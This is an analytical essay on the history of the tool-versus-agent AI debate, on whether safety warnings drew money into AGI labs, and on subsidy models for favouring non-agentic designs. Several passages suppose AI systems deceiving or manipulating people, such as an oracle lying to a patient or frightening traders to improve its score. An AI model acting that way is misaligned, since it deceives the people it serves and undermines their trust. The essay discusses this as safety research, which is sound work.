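The argument that tools are unstable goes back at least to a conversation between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. They spoke by phone in May 2011, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a summary of the call along with six weeks of emails.

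Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions shouldn't just report them. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered a powerful predictor that never improved itself. He replied a day later that such a system had an "inherent instability", because anyone could connect it to a simple "master" program with a goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

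Tallinn later added that groups with rival oracles would face enormous pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for a person. Gwern Branwen made the same argument at length five years later in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

Karnofsky agreed that the system would be very dangerous, but mainly because a greedy or malicious user could take over the world with it. Such a user would ignore safety research in any case. He thought the system would be safe in the hands of someone with good intentions who let other people impose checks.

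Tallinn put the chance of Karnofsky's scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%. For it to happen, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be a tool that had no side effects and that nobody could use to build an agent. Tallinn still wanted people to study such systems. He called them "just another specimen in the zoo of potential AGI-s" and thought researchers had to work out their properties before it was too late.

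### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky made the disagreement public in 2012. According to *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he had mostly heard three answers to the idea of tool AI. Some people said that powerful AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and this would turn it into an agent. Others said that an AI has to act to collect data, or that people would build agents anyway in a race for power.

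Karnofsky thought that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. He also thought that a tool could explain what data it needed and leave a person to collect it. If people raced to build agents, he argued, the world would need security measures to stop them, because people that reckless would be unlikely to wait for a theory of safe agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply was mainly about hidden dangers. "Show the user a plan" is easy to say in English, but a programmer has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the designers score the system on whether the patient ends up with accurate beliefs. The system could answer that the patient will certainly die soon. If the patient believes this and takes their own life, the disease is gone at no cost and the forecast was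 correct. If the designers instead score the system on how well things turn out, it may lie to the patient when a lie leads to a better outcome.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a tool's best suggestions. If an oracle proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold into the right shape. That example is weaker now because AlphaFold, itself a tool, can predict the shape. But the problem remains wherever no tool can check the suggestion.

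Yudkowsky then argued that safe tools and safe agents need much the same research. Both have to model the world and find the user's wishes in that model, so he would hire almost the same team for either. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who can predict an orange company's sales couldn't predict a banana company's. In the two-design model, he was claiming that spillover in safety research is high. If so, a field that studies only agents does little harm to tools. Karnofsky had told Tallinn the opposite, because he thought the main danger from a tool was misuse, which a theory of friendly agents does not address.

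Finally, Yudkowsky rejected the accusation of negligence. He argued that many respected people had proposed solutions to the dangers of AI, but hardly any had proposed tools first. The pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not, and neither had the leading textbook. Tool AI "might be the right suggestion", he wrote, but it wasn't so obviously right that the institute had to discuss it.

This is a fair defence against the charge of negligence, but it is also an admission that the institute had not given the idea priority. One participant in the 2012 discussion gave a more ordinary reason, saying that people there had often mentioned the possibility of a very useful AI that couldn't improve itself, but had often skipped it because it was so hard to think about.

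Yudkowsky said very little about competition. He did point out that a lot of software acts without asking, such as the program that adjusts a car's fuel mix, because human advice often isn't worth the trouble of getting it. But he used this to show that tools were not everyone's natural first idea, and he didn't predict that they would disappear.

### Unsafe, unstable or not worth studying

Arguing that tool AI is not automatically safe is different from arguing that it will not last. Better engineering might prevent the problems that could arise when someone builds and uses a tool. But even a perfectly safe tool might not last, because that depends on what other people do.

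People easily slide from arguing that safe non-agentic AI is difficult to build to arguing that somebody else will surely build an agent. A commenter on an AI safety forum complained that people make this switch when someone challenges the first claim, and added that if only the second is true, the obvious plan is to build an oracle and ask it how to deal with the agents.

Neither argument implies that researchers should avoid studying tool AI. Hidden dangers are a reason to study a design more closely. And if tools will be the leading form of AI for only ten years, people could most need reliable advice about agents during those years. Either argument supports not studying tool AI only if one also assumes that the work would be useless or harmful.

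A few people did take safety researchers' arguments as a reason not to fund alternatives to agents. In 2012, one commenter understood the Singularity Institute's position to be that agents were inevitable, and concluded that money spent on alternatives was irrelevant, however safe those alternatives might be.

A later post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) went further by discussing whether to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools. The worry was that the first capable agent could use whatever planning tools already existed. If it arrived while those tools were poor, it would have to rely on its own plans, but if it arrived ten years later, it could use superhuman ones. The post offered this only as a possible conclusion, after considering the opposite policy of restricting agents and promoting tools, and there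 is no sign that anyone acted on it.

The first premise is true because prominent safety writers argued from 2011 onwards that tool AI was dangerous, unstable or both. But Tallinn wanted people to study it and Yudkowsky thought it might be the right answer, so the advice to ignore it came mostly from commenters.

### How the main advocate of tools changed his mind

Karnofsky's change of mind is the best evidence about who believed these arguments. He had been the best-known supporter of tool AI, and he later ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that became one of the main funders of AI safety. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he now took the dangers of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains how his view of tool AI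 changed.

In 2012 Karnofsky suspected that AI experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had a strong argument against it, probably the difference between tools and agents. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the institute's concerns famous in 2014, he watched for AI researchers to raise that objection. He saw none do so, which was one reason he concluded that the distinction was less likely to matter than he had thought.

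Their silence was good evidence that the distinction did not explain the experts' lack of interest, but much weaker evidence about whether tools could work. Karnofsky concluded in the same document that no academic field had real expertise on the dangers of advanced AI, and that a lack of expert support shouldn't count for much against an argument. By that standard, it shouldn't have counted for much against tool AI either.

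He also learned more about reinforcement learning, and came to think it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had expected a tool to show its reasoning, but neural networks made it hard to see how a system reached its answer. He had known about both possibilities but thought them unlikely, until "seeing the excitement around deep learning and reinforcement learning changed my mind".

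That is a rare written record of a funder whose opinion of agents rested partly on other people's enthusiasm for the methods behind them. The enthusiasm had some basis, since reinforcement learning was producing impressive results. But such enthusiasm also spreads expectations from researchers to their funders.

Safety researchers' arguments had a smaller and less direct effect. As Karnofsky's opinion of effective altruists improved, he became more inclined to assume that they had reasoned carefully. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky's reply among his reasons for changing his mind about tool AI. He said he still saw potential in tool AI and had only come to think it more likely that it would prove infeasible.

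Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given key individuals, including himself, major weight in choosing causes and grants. But in the same document, he didn't mention any tool AI project that the foundation had turned down.

### What researchers said about their own choices

Steve Byrnes's 2019 post *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research* shows that the instability argument had reached people who might have worked on oracles. Byrnes wrote it to answer the view that researchers shouldn't even try to make oracles safe because oracles can't compete, and he cited Branwen's essay as a source of that view.

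His main reply was that the world will eventually have to agree not to build some powerful design, because there will always be a more powerful and less safe one. Stopping at oracles would make that agreement easier to enforce. An inspector could check that an AI only displays things on a screen, but couldn't easily check that an agent doesn't have too much impact. An employee who wanted to break the rules would also find it easier to remove the restrictions from a finished agent than to turn an oracle into an agent.

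Byrnes's post also drew a reply from someone who had given up on oracles but "originally really wanted this to work out". They had found that the idea failed as soon as they tried to design an oracle in detail, and they also thought that agents would always outperform a person with an oracle. The technical difficulty came first in their account, so they might well have given up even if they had never heard the instability argument.

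The same person said that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, dismissed oracles. This surprised Byrnes, because Christiano had helped write a well-known proposal for getting reliable answers out of AI. The commenter then admitted misreading a quotation in the post. Mistakes like this can spread beliefs about what a field has rejected, and usually nobody corrects them. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that his post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking, though he didn't say what had changed.

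In a discussion about why language models showed so little agency, another researcher wrote that he would keep working on futures with agents "because those seem like the dangerous ones". He had not yet heard of a plausible future in which people stuck to tools. He then thought of one, in which somebody uses a powerful tool to make it impossible for anyone to create an agent.

His comment gives two reasons. One is the instability argument. The other is that if tools are fairly safe, someone who wants to prevent disasters has less work to do on them, whether or not they last. Cancer researchers likewise neglect colds without relying on a forecast about them.

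In another discussion, a commenter said that tools would turn into agents. Someone replied that this was hardly an argument against research on tools, but that it unfortunately tended to come up in that context. The commenter agreed and said they hadn't meant it as one. So at least some researchers had noticed the argument discouraging work on tools, even when nobody intended it to.

Eric Drexler made the strongest public complaint, writing in 2023 that the habit of equating advanced AI with a single superintelligent agent had "skewed the balance of alignment research". His opinion deserves some weight because he had spent years close to that research, but he was also defending his own rival view of AI as a collection of services.

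But his complaint doesn't match the charge very well. He objected to one big agent, and some of the services he proposed are small agents. He listed inertia, bragging rights and the habit of imagining AI as a kind of person among the bad reasons for building such agents, but he didn't blame the argument that tools are unstable. He even thought dangerous agents might emerge easily and perhaps unavoidably. He wanted to add to the field's picture of AI, and he took for granted that research on agents was important.

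So the second premise is true of some people, and the third may be true of a few. All of this testimony comes from people who chose to write about the subject, mostly on the same few websites. Someone who heard in 2016 that oracles were hopeless and switched topics would probably have left no record of why. Interviews with former students, or a funder's file of rejected proposals, would be much better evidence, but neither seems to be public.

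### What safety researchers worked on

Safety researchers kept studying oracles. In 2012, the year of Karnofsky's complaint, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a long paper on how to control and use one. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The forum post *Tools versus agents* discussed Karnofsky's proposal using the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI lists plans that include curing all diseases and killing everyone, and a person has to choose one. The post described more problems with the proposal than its author had expected, but it treated the proposal as a serious one.

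In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers. Suppose an oracle predicts next month's oil price. A machine hides one answer in a hundred, chosen at random, and the oracle earns a reward only for the hidden ones. Since nobody reads those answers, the oracle can't increase its reward by frightening traders. Bengio and colleagues later used a similar idea in Scientist AI, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They cite the 2017 paper and say that an AI which only answers questions is not a new idea.

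Other projects had similar aims:

- Drexler's report came out in 2019 from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The author of the best-known book about superintelligent agents was therefore running the institute that published the main alternative.
- Open Philanthropy made several grants to Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could help people think through hard questions. Karnofsky's doubts about tools did not stop his foundation from funding this work.
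- Christiano, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving proposed "debate" in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them, so that people can get reliable answers to questions they couldn't settle alone. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists five new papers with "debate" in their titles.
- In 2023 a group that included Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published a long study of how to use models that only predict.

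LawZero is the most recent example. Its first donors included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI) and Tallinn. Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that oracles were inherently unstable, but 14 years later he helped to pay for one. Someone who believes the instability argument can therefore still support the alternatives.

This record shows that the field did not ignore non-agentic AI, but some of it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the paper by Armstrong and his colleagues treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, which made it a study of how to contain an agent. Debate also produces answers, but the debaters are trained to win, which makes them goal-directed by Bengio and colleagues' definition. Very little of this work tried to build a general system without goals, and the first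 well-funded attempt came only after 14 years.

Recent surveys show how much of the field's attention now goes to agents and to the models that companies sell. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical safety research from a list of 105. Overseeing and monitoring agents built on language models ranked fourth for overall promise. Nine experts gave it averages of 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for how much progress $10 million would buy in two years.

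A survey like this can't show that non-agentic designs deserve less investment, because its method would miss a promising area that few people study. The researchers mostly invited people who had already published on the listed topics, so a little-studied design would have few raters, and they left any topic with two or fewer ratings out of the ranking. Scientist AI would also rate poorly for progress within two years if it needs its own pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues warn, citing Merton, that newcomers and funders may follow the prevailing approach and crowd out less well-known work that could achieve more.

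Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting existing models so that they behave better, mostly inside AI companies. This is probably the largest single block of safety work. Companies hired these people to fix the products they were selling, which didn't require a theory about tools and agents.

### Other reasons to study agents

Much of the focus on agents would have developed even without the instability argument, because several other causes pushed in that direction.

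Commercial demand is the most obvious alternative explanation for the focus on agents. Safety researchers tend to study the systems that people use, and companies were going to build agents if customers would pay for them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Scientist AI and other less agentic proposals, but says that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight is still pushing AI towards autonomy. This is close to the instability argument, although the pressure on companies exists whether or not anybody writes about it.

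Reinforcement learning also had great prestige for reasons unrelated to safety. Richard Sutton, one of its founders, thinks the AI industry has lost its way, and argues in the abstract of his lecture at MIT's AI laboratory, CSAIL, that "most of all we need agents that learn continually". A student who wanted to work on the deepest problems in AI would have heard this from the field's most admired scientists. Reinforcement learning's results also impressed Karnofsky.

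The field's standard vocabulary made tool AI harder to notice. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which generations of students have used, defines AI as the study of agents, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Under this definition, a chatbot is an agent. *From AGI to ASI* likewise calls an oracle an agent whose only actions are text. Someone trained to think this way may see tool AI as an agent with few permissions rather than a separate subject to study.

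Safety writers contributed to this. Karnofsky quoted a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro that defines AI as having goals and taking actions. He objected that this definition assumed what he was disputing. The paper could have led readers to ignore tool AI without giving an argument against it.

The field was also very small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022, although a reader thought its newer count missed dozens of organisations. Arb Research's figure is higher, but it is for a later year and includes company staff who adjust commercial models. With so few people, almost every approach was short of researchers, including most of those concerning agents.

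### Preparing for the likelier danger

Even researchers who avoided working on tool AI because of the instability argument may have made the right choice. If agents are both more likely and more dangerous than tools, a small field should spend most of its time on agents.

Suppose agents have a 90% chance of dominating, and the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if they do and 2% if tools do. If a team of ten could reduce the 10% to 9.9% by working on agent safety, it would lower the overall risk by 0.09 percentage points. If the team developed tools instead, it would lower the overall risk by 0.08 points for each percentage point it added to the chance that tools dominate. Tools would be the better choice only if the team could raise that chance by more than about 1.1 points, which ten people could hardly expect to do while companies were spending billions on agents.

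By the same numbers, agent safety is also the better choice for the field as a whole. If 30 such teams each achieved as much, they would cut the overall risk by 2.7 points. To match that by working on tools, they would have to raise the chance that tools last by about 34 points, and it is hard to see how 300 people could have done that.

But the thirtieth team would probably achieve less than the first, because the others would already have taken the best ideas. If the thirtieth team could reduce the 10% risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it would do more good working on tools if it could raise their chances by more than 0.1 points. The defence therefore justifies having most of the field work on agents, but it doesn't justify leaving almost nobody to work on tools.

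It also depends on treating the 90% as something researchers can prepare for but not change. That is reasonable for one team, but less so for a foundation that funds a large part of the field, because it can pay for many teams and may change what others think is possible. In his account, Karnofsky treats the feasibility of tools as something to find out and doesn't discuss whether his own grants could affect it.

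The third premise is therefore unproven as a general claim. The instability argument probably moved some researchers away from tools, but even without it, demand, prestige, vocabulary and the shortage of people would have led the field to study mostly agents. The argument most likely reduced research on tools from a small line of work to a very small one.

### Would more research have changed what companies built?

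If a tenth of the 300 researchers had worked on non-agentic designs for the five years before LawZero opened, they would have done 150 person-years of work. At $200,000 per person-year, this would have cost $30 million, about the same as LawZero's launch budget. They could have tested ways to label training data or checked whether a model separates what is true from what people say, but they could not have trained a rival to the leading language models.

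Starting work on tool AI much earlier might not have helped. Before large language models, researchers had no general-purpose system to try most of these ideas on, just as the early supporters of deep learning had no suitable chips. Karnofsky imagined a tool built by copying the human brain's method of prediction, but nobody knows what that method is.

Language models are also the best evidence that safety researchers had little influence over which design companies chose. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020, predicted text and had no goals of its own. It was closer to Karnofsky's tool than to Yudkowsky's agent, and OpenAI built it even though safety writers had spent years describing AI as an agent. Some of them later said they hadn't expected so much intelligence with so little agency.

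According to one forum commenter, somebody connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line within a few weeks of its release and tried to make it act on its own. Startups such as Adept soon followed. Stronger research on tool AI would have given those developers a better model to connect, and it would not have stopped them from turning it into an agent.

Safety staff don't have much influence inside the companies either. Safety teams make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five leading AI companies covered by Arb Research. So the fourth premise is probably false for the industry as a whole. It is more plausible for Scientist AI, which might have had working experiments by 2025 if a few dozen people had started on it in 2020. Funders would then have had some results to judge, and LawZero might have raised its larger sums sooner.

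The arguments could also have had an effect through the few safety-minded people who gained power in the industry. Amodei listened to Karnofsky and Tallinn argue about oracles on a call in 2011, and ten years later he co-founded a company that now sells some of the world's most capable agents. Karnofsky, who once thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, now works there. If either had been convinced that tools were the better choice, a leading company might have tried harder to build them. But no public record shows that the instability argument determined their choice. On the 2011 call, Amodei complained that the Singularity Institute's concepts were so vague that they might not apply to whatever AI eventually arrived.

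## Whether warnings about powerful AI drew money into building it

People who warned about superhuman AI wanted the world to take the danger seriously and avoid it. In Merton's terms, they hoped for a suicidal prophecy. But their warnings may also have convinced some listeners that such AI was feasible, and that careful people had better build it before careless ones did. It could have happened like this:

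1. A warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that somebody can build such an AI.
2. It also implies that whoever builds it first, and keeps control of it, will gain enormous power.
3. Some people who believe this decide that nobody can stop the technology, so they found or fund a company to build it safely.
4. Other companies notice a new rival and spend more or move faster.

Sam Altman made the best-known version of this charge in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted by the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

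The last of these claims deserves some weight because Altman knows why he started OpenAI, but older records are a better guide. Yudkowsky had been criticising the company in public, and Altman was at least partly teasing him, since he joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

### DeepMind's first investors

Émile Torres, a philosopher and harsh critic of the safety movement, describes DeepMind's first funding in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before starting DeepMind. Hassabis then went to Thiel's house to ask for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million.

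Jaan Tallinn invested the following year. He had doubted that AI was dangerous until March 2009, when he spent four hours talking to Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care".

Tallinn is therefore a clear case of someone who heard a warning and then funded a company. Thiel's case is less clear, because he may have been attracted by the promise of AGI rather than worried about the danger. In those years, people who feared AGI often wanted to build it too. Yudkowsky started a mailing list in 2001 whose stated topics included speeding up the arrival of superhuman AI, and Legg contributed to it.

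Legg didn't get the idea of building AGI from a warning either. A commenter on the forum post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* points out that Legg had helped to popularise the term "AGI". DeepMind probably raised money sooner because of the conference, but its founders already knew what they wanted to build.

### "Someone other than Google"

The evidence about OpenAI is much better, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that the new organisation create "the first general AI" and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". Both emails are in *OpenAI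 Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Musk gave a similar account in court in April 2026, testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, dismissed his fears about AI and called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's alleged betrayal of its founding mission, so he had a reason to stress the mission's idealism. But his emails from the time support him. In February 2016 he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. If every company overestimates its competitors,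 they will all go faster than their rivals' actual progress requires.

On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because he thought the smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He eventually donated at least $38 million.

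In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and another OpenAI co-founder objected that Musk, a fellow co-founder, could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They had started OpenAI partly to keep Google from having that kind of control.

In March of that year Open Philanthropy, the foundation Holden Karnofsky ran, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. That October the foundation gave Yudkowsky's institute $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). By this reasoning, the sooner a funder expects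 powerful AI, the stronger the case for funding a company that is building it.

The grant came more than a year after OpenAI launched, so it cannot be the reason the company was founded. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### Anthropic and the cost of one more lab

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to Semafor's sources. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to safety work, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested (Anthropic 2021). Anthropic announced that Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective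 altruist, led the next round.

Funding from investors concerned about AI safety was therefore most important at Anthropic. But its founders could probably have raised a similar sum from ordinary investors, since they had worked on GPT-3 and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also joined the first round. The whole round was about 0.4% of what Anthropic raised in 2025.

Tallinn had mixed feelings about the investment. He was glad to have a company focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up everyone else.

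Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careless lab builds AGI first and 5% if a careful one does. A careful lab that joins the race with an even chance of winning cuts the overall risk from 10% to 7.5%. But if the extra competition makes both labs hurry, adding 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is 10.5%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. With these numbers, joining helps only if the hurry adds less than 2.5 points. Nobody knows the real figures, and a founder who is confident of being careful can easily underestimate the effect on rivals.

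Founders have repeated this reasoning several times. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that talk of a race can help create one. A government that believes its rival is racing may increase its own spending, which gives the rival good evidence of a race even if there was none before. The dangers they discussed include companies cutting corners on safety and conflict between countries. They also accepted that some of the talk reflected real changes. Companies were already competing for a small number of researchers, and China had announced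 that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Safety warnings aren't the only source of talk about an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used that idea to argue against safety regulation. Someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky could have got the idea from these companies that America had to build powerful AI first. An anthology that Cambridge's Bennett School published in June 2026 still included arguments against describing AI as a zero-sum competition.

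### Was it worse to be right?

In 2026 Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist, wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss effective altruists' worries about AI in 2015. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj replied that being right early may have done more harm than good, because people who saw how powerful AI could become went on to help build it. For example, a small group of effective altruists worked out early on that language models improve predictably as they get larger, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

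henryaj compares them with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard at first kept the idea quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pushed for an American bomb only when he thought that Germany was building one. In henryaj's view, the effective altruists went straight to building, at a time when it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on language models. henryaj also suspects that American labs started the race with China that they were trying to win.

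One reply is that companies would have built much the same systems anyway, only later. Large companies wanted AI researchers for their own reasons. In February 2016, one person OpenAI hoped to hire was earning about $765,000 a year in cash and shares at Google, and a second was earning $800,000 at Facebook. Commercial motives are even stronger now. Tallinn told the podcaster Steve Hsu in 2026 that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety. With that much money already going into AI, another warning is unlikely to attract many more builders. But the delay could have been one year or ten, and henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

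Warnings also led to safety work and some caution. Defenders of the warnings credit them with government AI safety institutes and outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI has published a 2015 email in which Altman planned to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. According to Tallinn, Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic's caution did not prevent the boom that followed. In 2026 Anthropic held back a more powerful model, Mythos, and Tallinn hopes such restraint will ease some of the pressure on its rivals.

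Tallinn told Hsu that he had no direct part in that decision, and that individual investors have had less of a voice as Anthropic has grown. By 2023 he had concluded that his original plan to steer AI companies by investing in them had failed. He had supported the letter calling for a pause, but the companies he had backed did not sign it.

Whether the warnings drew money into AI has no bearing on whether they were true. A chemist's warning that a compound is explosive is still true if it leads someone to make bombs with it. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* makes the same distinction, though the post argues that talk of doom speeds up AI. A commenter asked what people who see a danger are supposed to do if describing it only makes others want to build it. Staying silent would also have carried a risk, because companies might have reached the same point later with nobody prepared.

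### A faster race or a different design

Someone can warn about the dangers of AI far more capable than people without having any opinion on whether it will act as an agent or only answer questions. There is fairly good evidence that such warnings affected the pace of AI development, but only weak evidence that they affected the choice of design.

In his 2015 proposals to Musk, Altman discussed who should build general AI and who should own it, but not whether it should act by itself. When Anthropic announced its first funding, it promised systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust", and did not mention agents. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board gave him a chance to argue for tool AI. Open Philanthropy's list of what he expected to encourage there included alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research, but not tool AI.

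DeepMind and OpenAI both put a lot of early effort into agents that learned to play games. Their founders may have come to think of AI as an agent when they took in the warnings, but reinforcement learning was fashionable throughout the field, and Legg had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments before he helped found DeepMind.

The clearest case of a safety-minded person speeding up AI is Amodei's push to scale up OpenAI's GPT-3, which predicted text and was not an agent. According to an account by the journalist Karen Hao, quoted by henryaj, Amodei wanted to train the model on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to scale up more gradually, but Amodei got his way.

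Safety researchers affected AI design in one important way. Christiano and Amodei were looking for a way to make AI do what people want, and they helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned text predictors into useful but goal-directed assistants. This influence came from research on controlling AI, so it does not show that warnings drew investors towards agents.

A faster race could still hurt non-agentic designs indirectly. Scientist AI needs its own pretraining, and a company that expects a rival to overtake it within months has little reason to start over.

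## What could change the expectation, and at what cost

Anyone who wants investors to back non-agentic designs can either make those designs more profitable or convince investors that others will soon back them too. The two-design model gives the cost of each approach.

### The price of a switch

In the base case, agents have an intrinsic advantage of 1, increasing returns have a strength of 4, and there is no spillover. An investor who expects everyone else to stay with agents can earn 10 from an agent project or 5 from a tool project, so a subsidy for tools has to exceed 5 to change that investor's choice. The subsidy needed shrinks as investors expect more of the others to move to tools. It is 1.8 when they expect agents to get 60% of the money, and it reaches zero at the tipping point of 37.5%. When the expected share for agents is below that, the government can stop paying the subsidy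 because tools are the better investment without it.

An announcement could produce the same switch without a subsidy if it convinced investors that agents' share was about to fall below 37.5%. A speech probably wouldn't be enough, because each investor would doubt that the others believed it, but a guarantee might be. A government could promise to pay anyone who backs a tool project the difference if an agent project would have paid more. If all 100 investors in a market accept, each tool project pays 9 and a lone agent project would pay 6, so the government owes nothing. If only 30 accept, it owes each of them 2.6. As with deposit insurance, the promise is cheap only if people believe the government could afford to keep it.

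With a spillover of 0.8, a lone tool project benefits from most of the money spent on agents and returns 8.2, so a subsidy just above 1.8 will attract an investor. But spillover also makes it easy to switch back. Once everyone has moved to tools, a lone agent project would benefit from their work and return 9.2, compared with 9 for a tool project. Lock-in is so weak that the agents' intrinsic advantage draws investors back unless a subsidy or rule worth more than 0.2 stays in place permanently.

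| Spillover | Subsidy must exceed this to start the switch | Subsidy after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None, once agents' expected share is below 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | None, once agents' expected share is below 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | More than 0.2, permanently |
| 0.9 from tools to agents, 0.2 from agents to tools | 4.2 | More than 0.6, permanently |

In the last row, the switch is expensive for a government because tools gain little from progress on agents, and the subsidy can never end because agents gain a lot from progress on tools.

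A permanent subsidy can still be cheaper than a temporary one. If the government had to pay the full starting rate for two years, the switch would cost 10 per project with no spillover and 3.6 with a spillover of 0.8. In the second case, it could pay 0.2 a year for another 32 years before the total reached 10. The bigger problem may be political, since investors who expect a later government to end the subsidy will plan to return to agents.

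### When a temporary subsidy is enough

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models a similar problem in clean energy. Researchers choose between improving clean machines and improving dirty ones, and each improvement builds on earlier ones of the same kind. If dirty machines start far enough ahead, they have the larger market, so researchers keep working on them and the gap grows until there is an environmental disaster.

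A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Suppose dirty machines start out twice as good as clean ones, and whichever kind researchers work on improves by 10% a year. If a subsidy moves all the researchers to clean machines, these catch up in a little over seven years, and the researchers then have no reason to go back. If the government waits five years before it starts, catching up takes a little over twelve. (These numbers simplify the model, but they show why Acemoglu and colleagues find delay so costly.)

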